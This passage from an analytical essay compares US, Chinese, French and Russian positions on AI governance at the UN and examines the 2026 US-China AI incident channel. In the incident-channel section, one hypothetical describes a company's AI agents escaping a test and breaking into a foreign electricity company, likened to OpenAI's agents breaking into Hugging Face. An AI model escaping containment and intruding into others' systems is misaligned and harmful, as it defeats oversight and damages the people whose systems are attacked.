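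Kratsios returned to the Security Council in September 2026 and said that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". This was slightly milder than his speech a year earlier, since he objected to where the talks might lead rather than to the talks themselves. The United States had stayed away from the launch of the Dialogue in 2025 but sent a White House adviser to speak at the Geneva session, though its position on who should have authority had not changed.

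### What China supports

China has consistently defended the UN's role. In September 2025 Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu told the Security Council that AI governance must not become a game for a "club of wealthy nations", and he condemned the United States' technological barriers, clearly meaning its controls on chip exports. Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026) reports that China's ambassador, Fu Cong, made a similar argument a year later. He called AI the common wealth of humanity, said the UN should be the main channel for governing it, and asked for more influence for developing countries. He also said that every country has the right to choose its own AI technology, and that exclusive groups that force countries to take sides endanger global security.

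Very little of this would limit China. CSIS and Xinhua report no offer in either speech to let foreign inspectors into Chinese data centres or to restrict Chinese training runs. Fu did want better rules, emergency responses and cooperation across borders, and he wanted people to keep the final decision over military AI. But he also proposed a framework based on broad consensus, which would give any reluctant state a good chance of weakening it.

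Backing the UN also helps China. CSIS argues that rules made by consensus would dilute American influence, and that the American withdrawal leaves a gap for China to fill. Most of the UN's members are developing countries that already feel excluded from decisions about AI, so they are receptive to criticism of groups limited to rich countries.

In July 2026, 29 countries agreed in Shanghai to found the World AI Cooperation Organization, which had no Western members. The organisation makes China's position less purely multilateral than it sounds, because it is unclear why China needed its own organisation if the UN is the main channel. Fu presented it as a contribution to global governance that is open to everyone. Tanner and colleagues report that participants in a Brookings discussion that month saw it more as an exercise in appearances than as a set of clear commitments.

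The United States has also been building a group through its Pax Silica initiative, which began in December 2025 and concerns supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths. By the end of June 2026 the initiative had 24 signatories, including the EU and Germany, and 34 other countries had joined the United States in a statement that favoured economic growth from AI. So neither government objects to international arrangements as such, since each has set up one in which it has a leading place.

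### The US-China incident channel

During Trump's visit to China in May 2026, he and Xi Jinping agreed that their governments should hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). When Xi visited Washington in September, they gave the talks a formal structure and added the incident channel.

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' versions of the published terms, which are short and nearly identical. The United States and China will hold a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange in November, and will set up a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The main difference is that the White House said both sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers, while the Chinese text still uses the term AI.

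Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), public statements nearly two months later still left those questions open, along with who would staff the channel and what should happen after an alert. The article cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that, without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack. As of 17 November, the governments had not announced a date for the talks.

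Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, hoped to discuss more than alerts, and expected the American side to raise checks on advanced systems before their release and human authority over important decisions. Neither topic appeared in China's public summary. An agreement between the two countries on checks before release would be closer to the milder proposals for an AI agency than anything the UN has adopted, although it would involve only two countries.

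Either government could want the channel without trusting international institutions. Suppose an American company's agents escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese electricity company, much as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Washington would want Beijing to know quickly that nobody had ordered the attack. This reason is fairly specific to AI, because most weapons do not choose their own targets. Both governments also give up very little, as the channel sets no limits on AI and gives nobody a right to inspect anything. Each side can still keep quiet about an incident that would embarrass it.

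The channel may have come as much from generally improving relations as from worry about AI. Wu (2026) reports in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* that at the same summit the two countries agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing military crises, extended their trade truce by two months and settled a coal deal. Leaders who want a friendly summit need things to announce, and a channel with no defined duties is easy to agree on.

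### Explaining the positions

There are three plausible explanations for these positions. A government's general outlook may determine its position on AI, as it does on everything else at the UN. A government may instead want whatever helps it in the AI race, in which case leaders would avoid common rules and followers would ask for them. Or it may support international control because it fears AI. The table compares five cases.

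| Government | Place in the AI race | What it says about the danger | Position on AI at the UN |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | Leading | Serious enough for international declarations | Led the General Assembly's first AI resolution |
| United States, 2025–26 | Leading | Exaggerated | Rejects global governance |
| China | Second | People must stay in control | The UN should be the main channel |
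| France | Well behind | Capabilities must not outrun control | Wants rules and a global mechanism under the UN |
| Russia | Well behind | People must stay in control | Wants controls set by each state |

The AI race explains the current dispute between the United States and China quite well, but it does not explain the change in American policy. In December 2024, the United States chaired a Security Council meeting on AI, and Britain's deputy ambassador Kariuki thanked it for its international leadership in governing the technology, in *AI presents significant opportunities to support international peace and security*. The United States led the race then, as it does now. Being ahead can just as easily make a country want to write the common rules as want no rules at all. The race also does not explain why France and Russia disagree, since both are far behind.

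Some governments' positions on international AI bodies match how dangerous they consider AI. Trump has repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi has said it must develop under human control, according to *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026). China warned the Security Council in 2023 that AI must not become a "runaway horse", and its authorities published a third version of their AI safety framework in September 2026 (Zhang, 2026, *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting*). But Russia expressed the same concern for human control and drew the opposite conclusion about international bodies. The governments that ranked capacity-building above safety at Geneva still supported the UN's work.

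A government's opinion of the remedy may also affect what it says about the danger. CSIS suggests that the Trump administration opposes global rules partly because it doubts that AI poses large-scale risks, but the administration may also doubt the risks because it opposes the rules. In New Delhi, Kratsios complained that "risk-focused obsessions" become "excuses for bureaucratic management and centralization". His complaint could reflect this kind of solution aversion, though it is unclear from the speech which belief came first.

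General distrust of the UN is the best of the three explanations for the American position, provided that the evidence for it comes from outside AI. Otherwise the explanation is circular, because the evidence for the distrust is the same speeches it is meant to explain. There is plenty of outside evidence. In March 2025 the United States cast the only vote against creating an International Day of Hope. In January 2026 Trump ordered the government to leave 66 international organisations, including the IPCC, the usual model for the UN's AI panel. Anyone who knew this record and nothing about AI could have predicted that the United States would vote against the members of the AI panel the next month. On 22 September 2026, the day before the Security Council meeting, Trump told the General Assembly, "There is no global government" (IANS's *Trump criticises UN, multilateralism, declares 'there's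 no global govt'* (2026)).

The same comparison is harder to make for other countries because governments adopted the main UN texts on AI by consensus, which leaves too few recorded votes on AI to compare with votes on peacekeeping or trade. China's position at least matches its older doctrine of equality between states and non-interference. Russia's position is similar, as it demands national controls and decisions by consensus.

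This doctrine also helps explain China's position, since the UN usually needs its members' consent and China has a veto in the Security Council. China has not yet had to choose between its sovereignty and a UN body with real power over AI. If it accepted inspectors in its own data centres, that would be good evidence that something mattered more to it than sovereignty, and fear of AI would be a likely reason.

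The Trump administration's outlook does not explain all of its actions. In 2018 Trump rejected "the ideology of globalism" at the UN, but in 2019 his first administration endorsed AI principles from the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, and in 2020 it helped found an international partnership on AI. Those commitments were not binding, and AI mattered much less to the economy and security then. His second administration is also selective about the UN as a whole. Patrick and Zaritsky (2026), in *The UN Isn't Declining. It's Decomposing*, argue that it supports some of the organisation's functions while letting others wither, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump Said at the UN Was Important* (2026) finds that it is not ready to leave altogether. Its distrust seems strongest where an international body might make rules for Americans.

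That would account for the incident channel. A sovereigntist government can make a deal with a rival without accepting any authority above itself, as Reagan did in a far more demanding agreement on missiles. This outlook seems to explain why the United States went to Beijing instead of the UN. It may have wanted an arrangement at all because it was worried about AI, or simply because it wanted a successful summit. China calls the UN the main channel, but when it wanted a way to deal with AI accidents, it also made a direct arrangement with the government that mattered most, the United States.

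A change of US president would help to separate these explanations. If a more internationalist administration took office while American companies were still ahead and went back to leading UN resolutions on AI, the race would look like a minor cause. If it kept the present policy, the American lead would look more important than it does now. The comparison would still be imperfect, because the new officials might also differ from the old ones in how dangerous they thought AI was, as the Trump administration did from Biden's.
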